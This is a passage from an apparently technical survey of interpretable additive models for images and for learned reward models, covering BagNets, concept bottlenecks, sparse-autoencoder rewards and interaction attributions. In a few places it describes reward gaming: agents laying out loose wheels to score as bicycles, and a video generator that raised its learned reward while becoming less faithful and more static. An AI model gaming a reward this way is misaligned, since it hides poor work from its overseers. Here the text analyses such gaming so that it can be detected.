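Brendel and Bethge themselves reported a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 75% for the best earlier classifiers based on counts of local features. Their 17-pixel version about matched AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. So a sum over patches that each cover about 2% of the picture came within 5 to 7 points of a standard network from when the paper came out.

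The gap looks larger on the stricter top-1 measure, and it has since grown. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.1% for a medium-sized DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabeled images. That is almost 19 points above the best retrained BagNet, though DINOv2 also had far more training data.

BagNets keep much of their accuracy under an even simpler rule. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the network only counted the patches above the threshold. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original.

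### The interactions inside a patch

Like the bird network, a BagNet has order one in patches but can have a much higher order in pixel values, up to 3,267 for a patch of 33 by 33 pixels in three colours. A BagNet limits how far apart interacting pixels can be, whereas a GA2M limits how many can interact.

A GA2M and a sum over patches can each succeed where the other fails. In the earlier chevron task, where a GA2M explained none of the reward, 9-pixel patches would be enough for every chevron that doesn't wrap around the edge of the grid. The reverse can happen in a 224 by 224 pixel image where the top left and bottom right pixels are each on half the time, independently, and the reward is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. A GA2M can explain this reward with a single heatmap. A sum over 33-pixel patches explains none of it, because no patch contains both pixels and neither pixel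 is informative alone.

Nobody can plot g_c, but one can look at the patches it scores highest. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Flamingo patches showed beaks, which led to confusion with storks, and typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. Relying on fingers is the same kind of fault as relying on the dashboard light in the braking example, and a person can spot it without knowing anything about the network's layers. But high-scoring patches from a set of photographs don't show what else would score highly, and an agent trying to raise a learned reward might find patches that no photograph contains.

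Adding up evidence from patches is also a questionable way to compute a reward. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would. An agent rewarded by this score for building bicycles could score higher by laying out unconnected wheels instead.

### Whether ordinary networks also add up patches

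A BagNet's high accuracy shows that local evidence is enough for most ImageNet labels. Other networks could still reach the same labels by combining distant regions, so Brendel and Bethge ran several tests on standard networks.

One test scrambled pictures into textures with an algorithm that keeps local features but destroys the overall layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, fell only from 90.1% on the original pictures to 79.4% on the scrambled ones, many of which people found very hard to recognise. The algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden activations, so it probably preserves more of what VGG-16 responds to than of what people look for. It also doesn't work for ResNets, and researchers don't fully understand why.

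Brendel and Bethge also measured interactions directly by hiding squares spread across a picture, covering about a quarter of it, first one at a time and then all together. If a model sums scores over patches, hiding well-separated squares together lowers its score by the sum of the separate drops. They computed the correlation between the joint drop and this sum, and found that VGG-16 had few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had more. But a high correlation doesn't rule out strong interactions. It would be perfect even if hiding all the squares together always lowered the score by twice the sum of the separate drops.

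They also used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of a picture to hide from other networks. In each picture they hid the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about an eighth of the image. When the 17-pixel BagNet's heatmap ranked the squares, ResNet-50's probability for its original answer fell to an average of 0.26. With the best of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself, it fell to 0.38. The two networks evidently depend on many of the same places. But a network that multiplied the evidence from beak and foot would also fail if either were hidden, so this test can't establish that ResNet-50 adds its evidence.

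The closest thing to a fidelity measurement is the 0.88 correlation between the class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet and those of VGG-16. A rescaled BagNet would therefore account for roughly 77% of the variance in VGG-16's scores. A BagNet trained to copy VGG-16, instead of learning from labels as this one did, might do better. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks work at least partly like a BagNet, and that VGG-16 does so more than deeper networks.

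### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues tested the related idea that networks recognise objects by texture. They made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The corresponding figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test and reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy on new repainted pictures. With the same training, the 33-pixel BagNet reached only 48.9% and the 9-pixel version 10.0%. How well patch sums work on ordinary photographs therefore depends heavily on local detail that indicates the class.

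Later work disputes the size of the texture preference. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict pictures have the second object's texture across the background as well as on the object. A network that adds up local evidence would count the texture in both places. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

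Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the conflict pictures were hard for anyone to recognise. When networks could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape correctly 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Kim and colleagues built a clearer set with ten classes that people know by shape and ten by texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones. Newer networks, including DINOv2 and several trained to match images with captions, preferred shape. The new test measures how well a network recognises each cue in pure form, so it doesn't directly show which cue a network follows when the two conflict. The result may also depend on the choice of classes.

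The disagreement has continued. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. The test again used conflict pictures, so some of the same objections may apply. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that these models, which answer questions about images, are much worse than people at recognising abstract shapes but have less trouble with the shapes of familiar objects.

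### Whether the arrangement matters

A sum over patches might still describe a network that prefers shape, because a 33-pixel patch can contain a good deal of shape, such as an eye or the curve of a handle. Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into tiles and shuffled the tiles, and separately smoothed away fine texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

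| | 3 by 3 tiles shuffled | 6 by 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| CLIP, trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this dependence. The large drop for the basic ResNet-50 with small tiles is not evidence against a patch sum, because shuffling these tiles would also destroy nearly all of a BagNet's evidence. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so fewer than 3% of the possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one tile. Tolerance of shuffling does not show that a network ignores arrangement either, since people tolerated it best.

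Doshi and colleagues devised a better test for this purpose. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a second. A network passes only if it classifies both pictures correctly. A model that added up the tiles without regard to position would give both pictures the same scores and could get at most one right.

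BagNets scored about as low as chance, which is 1 in 81 with nine kinds of object. About three quarters of their 33-pixel patches cross a seam between tiles, so they might have found clues there, but evidently didn't. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels passed 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained with captions, passed 77.8%, although the two had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%). Networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much they combine distant regions.

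Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches could exchange information in DINOv2, which passed 61.1%. Restricting each patch in the middle layers to neighbours at most two patches away sharply reduced the score. Blocking those neighbours and allowing only more distant patches had little effect. The test pictures are generated paintings, and local clues may often be enough for photographs, even for DINOv2. But a sum over small patches clearly can't reproduce everything such a network computes, and a learned reward built on such a network could also depend on how the parts of an image are arranged.

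### Patch sums in medical imaging

Small patches may suit medical images better than photographs of objects. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five medical collections, shuffling tiles generally did less harm than on ordinary photographs, while removing colour did more. *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019) tested BagNets on brain scans, with patches from 9 to 177 pixels wide. Patch size made little difference to identifying a person's sex, with accuracy between 80.9% and 84.0%. It mattered more for estimating age, where the average error ranged from 3.9 to 5.5 years.

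The most thorough clinical evaluation concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease whose early signs are tiny bleeds and swellings in the retina. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 33-pixel BagNet on retinal photographs, with a penalty that pushes most patch scores towards zero so that the heatmap marks only a few places. On held-out images from the same source, the BagNet was 90.6% accurate, compared with 91.4% for a ResNet-50. On ten datasets from other sources, each network was more accurate on five.

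The researchers call the two networks comparable, but accuracy alone doesn't capture the full difference between them. The BagNet ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one 90.4% of the time, against 93.5% for the ResNet-50, and it detected 70.9% of diseased eyes, against 76.5%. But its heatmaps were much more precise. Of the regions it marked most strongly, 94.1% contained damage that eye doctors had also marked, compared with 65.6% for a gradient-based map of the ResNet-50. The researchers didn't measure how much of the damage the maps missed.

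Six ophthalmologists then screened photographs with different kinds of help.

| Help | Accuracy | Accuracy, mild disease | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 |
| Network's answer and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 |
| Answer, confidence and marked regions | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 |

Most of the overall gain in accuracy came from seeing the network's answer. The marked regions mainly saved time. They may also have helped with mild disease, but the 12-point improvement over the answer alone was not statistically significant. Three of the six doctors co-authored the study, and none of the doctors saw regions from a gradient-based map, so the study can't show that an additive network's explanations are more useful to doctors than other kinds.

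Djoumessi and colleagues say the loss of accuracy is small because early retinopathy causes very localised damage. They warn that the explanations may be poor in advanced cases, where damage can cover much of the retina. In an earlier paper, *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024), some of the same group tried to make the patch scores themselves easier to understand. Their BagNet compares patches of a retinal scan with typical examples it has learned, and it detected deposits under the retina about as well as less interpretable networks.

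*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a transformer to a BagNet to capture relations between distant parts of the retina, and still produces a heatmap for each class. But if the transformer passes information between patches before the network scores them, a patch's score may depend on the whole image. The heatmap can still show where the network finds evidence, but a doctor could not then assume that the same patch would get the same score in another eye.

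## Additive models over concepts, parts and internal features

For most goals, a person would rather read a term for "orange legs" than a term for a square of pixels. A separate program, the encoder, can turn each image into more meaningful features, such as "agent at goal" in the gridworld, and the additive model can then sum terms for those features instead.

### Named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that a person can name, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, by Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, applied this idea to the CUB bird photographs. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 numbers at each position in a 14-by-14 grid over the photograph. For each property, such as orange legs or a needle-shaped beak, a linear classifier turns those numbers into a score at every position, and the highest score becomes the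 property's value for the whole photograph. The researchers trained these classifiers on labels that mark where each body part is. An additive model can then use the resulting 278-column table as it would any other tabular data.

Instead of a separate network for every column, a neural basis model trains one network that produces 100 curves, h₁ to h₁₀₀, and mixes them to make the curve for each feature:

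fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀(xᵢ).

Each feature has one curve, which is shared by all the species and scaled by a separate weight for each. A reader therefore has 278 curves and a table of weights to examine, instead of 55,600 curves, one for each combination of feature and species. Pair terms work the same way, with 200 shared surfaces.

In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), the same three researchers, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, describe scalable polynomial additive models, which use a simpler kind of pair term, the product of two features. The 278 features form 38,503 pairs, so giving each pair a separate weight for each of 200 species would take 7.7 million numbers. The method instead adds up squares of weighted sums of the features. Each square gives every pair a weight, because expanding (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)² produces the term 2u₁u₂x₁x₂. All species share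 the same 800 squares, and each species has its own multiplier for each square, so about 380,000 numbers are enough. Adding cubes of such sums brings in three-way products. The method also takes the square root of each feature before squaring, so that a pair contributes √(xᵢxⱼ), on the same scale as the features.

The table compares these models on three image collections. The first two columns give the percentage of birds identified correctly in CUB and in the much larger iNaturalist collection. The third gives average precision, in percent, for finding and labelling household objects using 2,618 named features.

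| Model | Order | 200 bird species | 1,486 bird species | Household objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 74.5 | 39.3 | 19.2 |
| Neural basis model | 1 | 76.8 | 42.3 | 21.7 |
| Neural basis model with pairs | 2 | 77.7 | 46.8 | 23.8 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 77.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| Polynomial | 3 | 77.4 | 46.8 | 23.7 |
| Unrestricted network | any | 76.8 | 45.8 | 23.8 |

Single-feature curves matched the unrestricted network on the smaller bird collection. On the larger one, adding pair terms gained 4.6 percentage points and put the additive model slightly ahead of the network. Three-way terms made little difference anywhere. In Enouen and Liu's bird experiment, sums over single patches did far worse than a full network.

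However, the unrestricted network in the last row also receives only the concept scores, not the photographs. Its results suggest that the step from concepts to species requires few high-order interactions, but they don't show whether the same is true of the step from pixels to concepts. Enouen and Liu's models had to do both steps. iNaturalist has no labels for body parts, so for the 1,486 species the researchers reused the detectors they had trained on CUB. The 46.8% therefore does not prove that the "orange legs" score still tracks orange legs in the new photographs.

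Models with pairs also have many terms. Dubey and colleagues found that a polynomial model of the 200 species stayed competitive with only 6% of the possible pairs, but that is still about 2,300 pairs. The product terms do not average to zero over their own features, so a concept's pair terms can include part of its single-feature effect.

The researchers also tested whether people could follow the explanations, with 150 participants for each version. Participants first studied eight bird photographs with the model's explanations. They then saw new explanations without the photographs and guessed which of two species the model had chosen. They were right 71% of the time with the seven largest terms of the polynomial model, about three of which were pairs. Accuracy was 67% with a linear model and 65% with LIME, which explains one prediction of an unrestricted network by fitting a small linear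 model around it. The researchers dropped everyone who got the first question wrong, so these figures probably overstate accuracy for all three methods. Explanations with more than seven terms made people less accurate.

This experiment tested whether people could follow the sum, so a participant could do well even if the "orange legs" score responded to something other than orange legs.

### Part detectors that a person can look at

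Named concepts need labels, and someone has to choose the names. In *INAM*, Hüls, Perschewski and Stober avoid both requirements by learning the features and the additive model together. The encoder is a single layer of 256 small templates, each 13 by 13 or 15 by 15 pixels in the best models. It slides each template over the image, measures how well it matches at each position, and keeps only the strongest match. A neural additive model then converts the strength of that match into evidence for or against each class.

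Because there is only one layer, each template can be viewed as a small picture. On handwritten digits, one template looks like an arch, and the curves for that template show that a strong match raises the scores for 2 and 3.

This design can solve the chevron task, where no sum of one- and two-pixel terms explained any of the reward. A template with the three pixels of ">" has a strongest match of 3 for a right-pointing chevron and 2 for a left-pointing one, provided the chevron doesn't wrap around the edge of the grid. A single curve that maps a match of 2 to 0 and a match of 3 to 1 then reproduces the reward exactly. Because only the strongest match counts, extra wheels add nothing, which avoids one fault of the BagNets, in which five loose wheels counted for more than a bicycle. But a wheel and a handlebar lying side by side would still score as well as the same parts properly assembled.

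Hüls and colleagues report the following accuracies.

| Images | INAM | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 93.9% (linear model) |
| Slides of bowel tissue | 87.3% | 87.4% (earlier classifier) |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes | 60.2% | 93.6% (110-layer network) |

They conclude that INAM works when the patterns in the images vary little. That makes sense for a single layer of fixed templates. Strokes and tissue textures look similar across images, but a cat in a new pose may match none of the templates that fitted earlier cats.

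Training penalises templates that resemble one another, but Hüls and colleagues found that the penalty had only a slight effect. If two templates still respond to similar strokes, effects can shift between their curves, as with any correlated features.

The researchers also draw a picture of the evidence for each decision by placing the templates that favour the chosen class where they matched best. When they kept only the positive parts of these pictures and gave them back to the model, it chose the same class 82% of the time. Some of the other 18% may be decisions that depended on evidence against other classes, which the pictures leave out.

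### One term for the whole picture

Some predictions use a picture alongside ordinary measurements. Reuter, Thielmann and Saefken (2024), in *Neural Additive Image Model*, give the entire picture one term in the sum:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + f_img(z),

where z is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from the picture. The tabular features keep their usual curves. The image term has too many inputs to plot, so the researchers use a diffusion autoencoder, whose decoder can turn any list z back into a realistic picture. They encode two photographs, move from one list to the other in equal steps, decode a picture at each step, and plot the value of f_img beside it. A reader then sees a face gradually change and the predicted outcome change with it. Alternatively, one can shift a single photograph in a direction associated with a property such as age.

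They tested the method on invented data where the true effects were known. In one set, each picture showed a white square on grey, and the outcome depended on the square's horizontal position and three ordinary features. In another, it depended on how red a plain coloured picture was. The complete model predicted the outcomes almost as well as the added noise allowed. To check the image term, the researchers compared its estimated effects between 1,000 pairs of pictures with the true effects. For the squares, the estimates explained 99.6% of the variation when the true effect was a straight line, and 88.2% when it was a fourth power. In both sets, though, only one property of the picture affected the outcome, whereas real photographs vary in many ways at once.

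Reuter and colleagues then predicted Airbnb prices from the host's profile photograph and six features of each listing. Adding the photograph raised the share of variance explained from 41.1% to 47.8% in Cape Town, and from 46.6% to 50.1% in New York. When they shifted all the Cape Town photographs in the direction for "attractive", the predicted prices rose. A map of important pixels would not reveal this effect, which anyone checking a learned objective would want to find.

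The cause of the effect is less clear. The six features left out each property's location, although the data included it, so the photograph may partly stand in for the neighbourhood. The direction for "attractive" comes from a classifier trained on a separate collection of labelled faces. If attractive faces in that collection also tend to be younger or better lit, moving in this direction changes age and lighting too.

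The model is additive between the photograph and the other features, but any number of pixels can interact inside the photograph's term, f_img. Each plot shows f_img along only one path between two photographs, and a different pair could give a very different curve.

### Rewards as sums of internal features

A trained network already computes many features of its own, but a single number inside it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It converts the network's internal state x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

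z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b.

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constant b until x̂ is close to x. Researchers hope that each entry of z then stands for one recognisable property.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model from such features. It scores a chatbot's written answers and does not handle images. They first trained the autoencoder on the internal states of a language model, halfway through its layers. They then removed the later layers and made the reward a weighted sum,

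reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … .

Finally, they fitted the weights to human comparisons of answers, using the formula Christiano and colleagues used for video clips. During this step they held the autoencoder fixed but kept training the language model's layers below it. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any one answer.

On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models identify good answers, this version scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on a language model of the same family. Restricting the reward to a sum of internal features therefore did not visibly lower the score. The weights can also be edited. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, rewards rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. In a weighted sum, changing one weight can affect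 only the answers for which that feature is active, so this result shows that the feature is active mainly for good answers to safety questions, as it should be.

GPT-4o wrote each feature's label after reading passages that activated the feature. Some labels fit the published examples poorly. One feature, labelled "ethical considerations", has a positive weight, but it also activates on a stock offer to answer further questions. A chatbot trained on this reward might learn to end its answers with that offer. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", also activates on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

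Other work on text rewards has similar aims. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for safety features inside an existing reward model, without rebuilding the model as a sum. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) predicts named concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, and reduces the amount of labelling needed by asking people only for the concept labels expected to be most informative.

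The closest counterparts for images each share part of this design. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and has language models name each feature based on the images that activate it most. It uses the named features to classify images rather than to compute a reward.

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) builds a reward for images from named questions instead of sparse features. A vision-language model answers 61 yes-or-no questions about each image, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes". The questions cover 18 aspects of an image, each with several grades, and the answers about an aspect together give its grade. If the answers are consistent, the weights for each aspect add up to a step function of its grade, so the reward is in effect a GAM with 18 curves.

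This reward matched people's preferences on 81.7% of an established set of image pairs, compared with 83.5% for the best black-box reward model. On the researchers' own set of 500 pairs, it scored 59.5% against 57.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A video version with 64 questions outperformed competing models on six-second clips, with 72.1% against 62.5%, but most of those models were designed for still images.

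Xu and colleagues also trained a video generator on the reward, which shows a practical use for a readable sum. Ordinary training raised the generator's total score from 4.303 to 4.515, but the part for matching the user's request fell from 1.733 to 1.697 and the part for movement fell from 0.053 to 0.034. The generator had raised other parts of the score by making videos that were less faithful to the request and more static, which would not have been visible from the total alone. The researchers then trained only on pairs in which one video was at least as good as the other in every dimension. The total rose to 4.573 and the score for matching the request to 1.766, but movement, at 0.042, remained below its starting value. All these scores come from the learned reward itself, so we can't tell from them whether the generator also found ways to get undeserved "yes" answers.

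### What a concept score can carry

The main objection to all these proposals is that they move the interactions into the encoder instead of removing them, and the encoder is usually a large network that nobody has explained. A vision-language model may combine thousands of pixels to determine whether a picture is sharp, and the weight on its answer doesn't show how it reached that answer. Any mistake the encoder makes is also carried into the sum.

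A related problem is concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the beak is visible in half of all photographs, and a detector for orange beaks is always right on those. When the beak is hidden, the detector's score depends on how common orange beaks are against that background, and is 0.6 over water and 0.3 over land. Half of the photographs show water, whether or not the beak is visible.

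Suppose an additive model has to tell water from land using only the "orange beak" score. It could be right 65% of the time if it used the bird's true beak colour, but 82.5% of the time with the score, because the score reveals the background whenever the beak is hidden. The model's curve would rise with the score, and a reader would probably conclude that the model relies on beaks.

Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't always fix the problem. The table gives the best possible accuracy for this example and for a variant in which the guesses are 0.4 and 0.3.

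| What the additive model sees | Guesses 0.6 and 0.3 | Guesses 0.4 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True beak colour | 65% | 55% |
| Detector's score | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Score rounded to yes or no | 82.5% | 52.5% |

In the variant, both guesses round to "no", so rounding removes the leak. Accuracy drops slightly below the accuracy with the true colour, because every hidden beak now counts as not orange. In the original example, the guesses round to different answers and the leak is as large as before. VisionReward uses only yes or no answers, which limits how much information each can carry, but all 61 together may still carry a good deal of unintended information.

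Another remedy is to train the concept detectors first and freeze them before training the additive model, as Radenovic, Dubey and their colleagues do for the bird photographs. Because the detectors are not trained to improve the final prediction, training does not push them to encode extra information about the species. The problem in the orange beak example can still occur, because the detector's best available guess about the beak depends on the background.

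Training is less constrained in the text reward model, because the layers below the autoencoder keep changing to fit human comparisons and this step no longer includes the goal of rebuilding the internal state. Training can therefore use any of the features to carry any information that predicts people's choices. Zhang and colleagues label the features afterwards, so the labels are not out of date, but nothing in the training keeps each feature tied to one property.

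When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4. They take this as evidence that the reward benefits from the structure of the sparse features, and the drop does support that. But 68.4 is still higher than GPT-4o's 64.9 on the same test. A weighted sum can evidently predict preferences quite well from features that don't come from a trained autoencoder, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the features mean what their labels suggest.

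A similar control would be useful for named concepts. The 278 bird scores are linear functions of a network's activations, and 278 arbitrary linear functions might also preserve much of what distinguishes the species. If a model using arbitrary functions came close to 77%, then choosing functions to match named concepts would add little accuracy.

INAM avoids much of this problem because its encoder is simple enough to inspect. A template that responds to water would look like a patch of water and would have no misleading label such as "orange beak". However, using this simple encoder lowers accuracy on small colour photographs by 33 points.

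### Testing whether sparse features match their labels

One can also test a feature directly by changing only the property of the picture that it is supposed to represent. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2.

They began with photographs that people had labelled with the properties of a bird or the objects in a scene. For each label, they searched for the sparse feature whose activity best matched it. A concept is sometimes split between features, with one responding to stripes, for example, and another to bellies, so they also allowed up to three features to represent a label together. The concept then counts as present if any of them is active.

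A feature can match a concept well by coincidence. For example, a feature for water would match "orange beak" fairly well if most orange-beaked birds in the collection were swimming. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pairs, one property changes, such as a solid breast becoming spotted, while the bird's pose and background stay the same. In the scene pairs, one kind of object disappears. A classifier and human reviewers checked the edits.

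Their score for a set of features is

(average change for the added concept) − (average change for the removed concept),

where the change in a picture pair is +1 if the concept's features switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 if nothing happens. Suppose that turning solid breasts into spotted ones switches on the "spotted" features in 40% of pairs and switches off the "solid" features in 30%, with no changes the wrong way. The score is then 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, out of a possible 2. For scenes, where objects only disappear, the highest possible score is 1.

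Trained autoencoders scored well above untrained ones and random activity, which both scored near zero. Three measures from earlier research were less reliable. One rates a feature by how similar its most activating images are, and it barely distinguished trained autoencoders from random activity. Another gave untrained autoencoders higher scores than trained ones. Someone who relied on these measures could conclude that meaningless features were interpretable.

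Klotz and colleagues also compared autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features. Those with more features often matched the human labels better but responded less reliably when the labelled property was edited in the picture. For one common type, trained on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the score for responding to edits peaked at a smaller number and then fell sharply. Other types were more stable. Across all the autoencoders trained on scenes, a better match with the labels did not predict a better response to edits, and the relation was negative when one feature was used per label. The researchers recommend using a moderate number of features.

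If the same holds for text, it is a concern for the reward model with 65,536 features, because its labels came only from passages that activated each feature. Those passages are evidence that a label matches its feature, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues' change to the safety weight can replace a test that changes one property of an answer. The results may not carry over to text, because language models and their autoencoders differ from the ones that Klotz and colleagues tested.

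Detectors trained on labels also did better on images. Klotz and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each concept on the same network outputs, and these classifiers matched the labels considerably better than any sparse features did. The networks evidently encode more about the concepts than the autoencoders separate into individual features. A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to label, but for properties that people can name in advance, detectors trained on labelled examples seem to give more trustworthy scores.

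Leakage in a narrower sense was less of a problem. When an edit changed one property, the features matched to other properties stayed mostly the same. But the test only covers labelled properties, so a feature could also respond to lighting or camera angle without affecting the result.

The test also treats every feature as either on or off, but a weighted-sum reward multiplies each weight by the feature's strength. A feature could therefore pass the test by switching on for the right pictures, yet still distort the reward because it is far stronger in some of them than in others.

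## Finding groups of interacting pixels in an image classifier

An additive model over concepts leaves the interactions between pixels inside the encoder. Another approach is to search a photograph for groups of pixels that jointly affect a trained classifier's score, without changing the classifier, and show a person the most important groups. The number of possible groups is astronomical, so this can help only if a few of them account for most of the score.

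### The Harsanyi dividend

The Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory, measures the part of a group's effect that no smaller group explains. To compute it, one first chooses a filler for absent features, such as black. Let v(T) be how much the score rises above that of an entirely filled picture when only the features in T are visible. The dividend of a group S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

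where the sum covers every group T inside S, including S itself. The table works this out for an invented classifier's "cardinal" score, with three regions of the photograph as features.

| Visible regions | Score above blank | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2 | 2 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 |
| Crest | 0 | 0 |
| Beak and mask | 5 | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 |
| Beak and crest | 2 | 2 − 2 − 0 = 0 |
| Mask and crest | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 |
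| All three | 9 | 9 − 5 − 2 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4 |

The crest adds nothing alone or with one other region, but it adds 4 when the beak and mask are both visible. SHAP would divide that 4 equally among the three regions and give the crest about 1.3, which doesn't show that its effect depends on the other two.

The dividends add up to 9, the score of the full picture. For any partly filled picture, the dividends of the fully visible groups add up to its score. These sums hold for every function, so they are not evidence that this one is simple. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 dividends, so the list helps a reader only if nearly all of them are close to zero. Dividends describe one picture compared with one filler, whereas the terms of a functional ANOVA average over data.

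A dividend can also mislead someone who reads it as the group's contribution. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, discuss a review containing the words "bad" and "awful". If each word alone lowers the predicted rating by 3 and both together lower it by 4, the pair's dividend is +2 because the words overlap in meaning, even though neither makes the review more positive.

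### From single pixels to groups

Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, gives each pixel its own score. It averages the gradient for each pixel along a straight line from a blank picture to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. For the product x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, with a blank value of zero, each pixel's score is 3.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which extends this to pairs by applying the procedure again to each pixel's score. In the same example, it gives 3 to the pair and 1.5 to each pixel alone, whereas the Harsanyi dividend gives all 6 to the pair. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) compares such methods on six desirable properties. Integrated Hessians satisfies all but one, that a group whose effect is separate from everything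 else should be credited with exactly that effect.

Tsang and colleagues' own method, Archipelago, avoids derivatives. To test whether features i and j interact, it computes

f(both visible) − f(only i visible) − f(only j visible) + f(neither visible).

It does this once with all the other features visible and once with all of them filled, then averages the squares of the two results. Pairs that share a feature merge into one group. A group's score is the classifier's output with only that group visible, minus its output for the blank picture, so the three regions in the cardinal example would score 9 rather than 4.

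For photographs, the features are small regions of similar colour, and the filler is an image whose values are all zero. Tsang and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the groups it found tended to include the large blood vessels near the heart. A doctor could judge whether those vessels are a plausible sign of the disease.

They also compared the scores of image segments with human labels. A method did well if it gave high scores to segments showing the object that the classifier named. Archipelago scored 0.919 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.786. But the labels mark only the object, and the classifier may rely on other parts of the image. If a network recognises a tench by the angler's fingers, an accurate explanation would score lower for highlighting them.

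### How H-Sets builds and scores a group

Regions are coarse, so Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, work with individual pixel values. The table of second derivatives for all pairs, called the Hessian, would have about 23 billion entries for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. They therefore compute it one row at a time, starting from promising pixels:

1. A separate program, the Segment Anything Model, divides the photograph into regions.
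2. In one region, Integrated Gradients picks the pixel value with the highest score as the starting point.
3. The method computes the second derivative of the class score with respect to the starting value and every other value, and adds those where it exceeds 0.5 to the group.
4. It repeats the search from the values it has just added, until the group has 2,000 members (3,000 for the bird photographs) or nothing more qualifies.
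5. It starts again in another region, until it has five groups.

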